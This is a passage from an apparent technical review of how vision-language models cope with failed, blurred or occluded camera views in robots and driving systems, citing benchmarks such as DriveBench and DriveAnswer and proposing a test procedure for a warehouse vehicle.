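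One way to reduce the risk is to stop using an imagined view once it seems unreliable. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act under Visual Interruptions with Vision-Language-Action Models*, did this for robots whose cameras fail during a task. If the fixed cameras fail, their system, MINT, predicts both the missing views and the wrist view. The wrist camera still works, so MINT can compare its real view with the predicted one. If the two differ too much, or another check fails, MINT stops using the predictions for the rest of the task.

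MINT also trains the robot's model with some camera views missing, which helped more than the predictions did. The researchers cut off one or more cameras 30% of the way through tasks that the model, GR00T N1.5, could complete with every camera working. With predictions but without this training, the model completed about 29% of the tasks after losing the wrist camera and 32% after losing the fixed cameras. Adding the training raised these figures to about 46% and 52%. The predictions added about 10 percentage points when the fixed cameras failed and nothing when all the cameras failed.

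Training with missing views gives the model no extra visual information during the task, so much of the original failure came from unfamiliarity with missing input, not from a lack of information. Jiang and colleagues also report better results on a real robot, though they ran only ten trials for each task and condition.

### Driving questions with damaged or missing pictures

Some driving systems use a vision-language model to describe the scene or explain a decision. In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models on DriveBench, a benchmark of 20,498 questions and answers about what is on the road, what will happen next and what the car should do. They degraded the pictures in 15 ways, simulating conditions such as fog, an obstacle on the lens and a failed camera, and also tested the models with completely black pictures.

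Most models' scores barely changed with the damaged pictures, whereas people did much worse. The black pictures show why this isn't good evidence of robustness. These are accuracies, in per cent, on multiple-choice questions about how a road user is moving, where random guessing gets 33%:

| Model | Clean picture | Black picture |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 59.5 |
| Qwen2-VL (7B) | 59.0 | 56.5 |
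| LLaVA-1.5 (13B) | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT (7B) | 55.0 | 34.5 |
| Qwen2-VL (72B) | 60.0 | 23.5 |

People scored 93.3% with clean pictures. The pictures didn't help GPT-4o (its visual gain was slightly negative), so damaging them could reveal very little. The questions include the camera's name and the road user's position in the picture, which helps a model guess. LLaVA-1.5 answered "Going ahead" whatever the damage. If it also did so with clean pictures, that answer was right half the time, so random guessing is too low a baseline.

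The larger Qwen2-VL's accuracy fell below random guessing, perhaps because it sometimes declined to answer, which would be sensible with a black picture. Telling the models what was wrong with the pictures also made most of them less accurate, and some replies then said the question couldn't be answered. The models seldom mentioned the damage unless told about it.

DriveBench provides little evidence of how models handle road users hidden behind other vehicles, because Xie and colleagues removed questions that overlap or occlusion made confusing. The models they tested also date from 2024 or earlier.

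Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, tested newer models, including Qwen3.5-9B and NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5. To imitate a dirty lens, they heavily blurred two to four randomly placed ovals in each picture. On one set of questions about street scenes, Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy fell from 42.1% to 40.9% and Alpamayo's from 50.0% to 43.6%. LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy hardly changed (44.5% and 44.7%), but its confidence scores became less reliable at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The chance that a right answer scored higher than a wrong one fell from 64.7% to 60.2%.

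Random ovals often miss the object that a question is about. Nguyen, Chowdhury and Das (2026), in *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision–Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, instead removed the evidence needed to answer each question. In their benchmark, DriveAnswer, models get every question twice, once with enough camera views and moments to answer it and once without. In the second case, the model should decline to answer, and even a correct guess counts as an error.

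The five models tested answered 30% to 71% of the questions for which they lacked enough evidence, and declined 7% to 17% of those for which they had enough. The best model, Gemma 4, correctly handled both versions of a question, with and without enough evidence, 44% of the time. On questions about how road users were moving, Qwen3-VL-8B was right 83% of the time when it had enough evidence, but it handled both versions correctly only 1% of the time because it almost always answered even without the evidence.

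After extra training on such pairs, Gemma 4 answered without enough evidence in 0.4% of cases and Qwen3-VL-8B in 1.7%. Both also became more accurate when they had enough evidence, so they weren't just declining more often. But the same process produced the training and test questions by removing whole views or moments, so it's unclear whether the models would decline as reliably when mud covers part of a lens.

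### A test procedure for deployers

These results suggest how to test a model before deploying it. Suppose a warehouse vehicle uses a vision-language model to check whether a person is in the aisle ahead, and drives on if the answer is "no". The deployer has 1,000 pictures from the vehicle's camera, 100 of which show a person.

The deployer should first measure the no-image baseline. In this example, the model always answers "no" without a picture, so it scores 90%. If a system also receives its speed or earlier movements, the test should keep those inputs, as He and colleagues did.

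Next, the deployer should cover the evidence that the task needs and compare the result with random covering. All of these numbers are invented:

| Picture | People found, out of 100 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 96 | 98.7% |
| No picture | 0 | 90.0% |
| Random patches over 30% of the picture | 92 | 98.3% |
| Boxes hiding 70% of each person | 35 | 92.6% |
| The same boxes beside each person | 94 | 98.5% |

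Random covering looks safe because a person who spans 40 patches keeps about 28 of them, which is usually enough to recognise someone. When the boxes are in front of the people, accuracy is still 92.6%, but the model misses 65 of the 100 people and loses 70% of its visual gain. Boxes placed beside the people do little harm, so the loss comes from hiding the people.

The deployer should then edit the images so that the right answer changes, as in the object swaps described earlier. Replacing each person with a trolley should change the answer to "no", and adding a person to an empty aisle should change it to "yes". If the model finds people near the loading bay but misses them in aisles where people rarely walk, it is probably relying on scene context.

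The tests should use the vehicle's own cameras and cover several levels of severity. Fixed levels, such as 25%, 50% and 75% of a person hidden, are easier to interpret than LIBERO-Occ's relative ones. *Pictura* (2026) reports a graded test like this, in which a driving model's braking response to a road user weakened as more of them was hidden and disappeared when they were completely hidden.

Results from one camera or kind of image damage may not apply to another. In *GWMDriveVLA*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) ranked 11 driving models on clean pictures and again on pictures with simulated snow, and 17 of the 55 pairs of models changed order. When they trained a model on blurred and darkened pictures, it became more robust to those and to motion blur, but barely more robust to other kinds of damage.

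Finally, the model needs to be able to answer "can't tell". Suppose that with boxes in front of the people, the invented model answers "yes" 35 times, "can't tell" 40 times and "no" 25 times. If the vehicle stops for both "yes" and "can't tell", it drives towards 25 people instead of 65. The deployer needs to count how often the model answers "can't tell", including for clear, empty aisles, where each such answer causes an unnecessary stop.

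A hundred pictures of people are too few to show that such errors are rare. Even if the model missed nobody in 300 independent tests, the deployer could be only 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of people under those conditions. If the system chooses its own movements, the deployer should also run the same tests in a simulator or a safe test area to see what each error leads to.

### Remedies outside the model

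The wrist-camera results from LIBERO-Occ are the best evidence here that a second camera helps, although they come from a simulation. The benefit depends on where the camera is, since the same object would often block a second camera placed next to the first. *SteerVLA* (2026) attributes some of its driving model's failures to having only a front camera, which can't see vehicles approaching from the side or behind. It proposes adding cameras but doesn't test this.

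A second camera can also create a weakness if the model comes to depend on it. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, GR00T N1.5 normally used a wrist camera and fixed cameras. When the wrist camera failed 30% of the way through picking up and moving an object, the model completed only 16% of the tasks it could do with every camera working. The figure was almost the same when the fixed cameras failed instead. Deployers who add a camera should therefore train and test the model with each camera missing.

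In those tests, the system also received a signal identifying the failed camera. A dirty lens or a frozen picture may not produce one, and DriveBench suggests that a model often won't report the problem. A separate program could look for frames that never change or areas that stay blurred while the vehicle moves. Such a program wouldn't detect a person hidden behind a pallet, because the camera would be working normally.

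In that case, the system could ask for a new picture, perhaps after moving the camera. DriveAnswer offers some indirect support for this. It includes 201 questions that test whether a model can use a second camera view to recover missing information. When the extra view gave it enough evidence, Gemma 4 answered only 55% of these correctly. For nearly all of the questions it got right, it also declined to answer when the evidence was insufficient.

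*I-Perceive* (2026) presents a model that chooses where the camera should look next. In its test, the model starts with one picture and an instruction, picks a new camera position, receives the view from there, and repeats. The test measures how much of the relevant scene the camera covers. To justify using such a system in the warehouse, the deployer would also need to know how many more people the vehicle detects after a second look, and how often it has to stop to take one.
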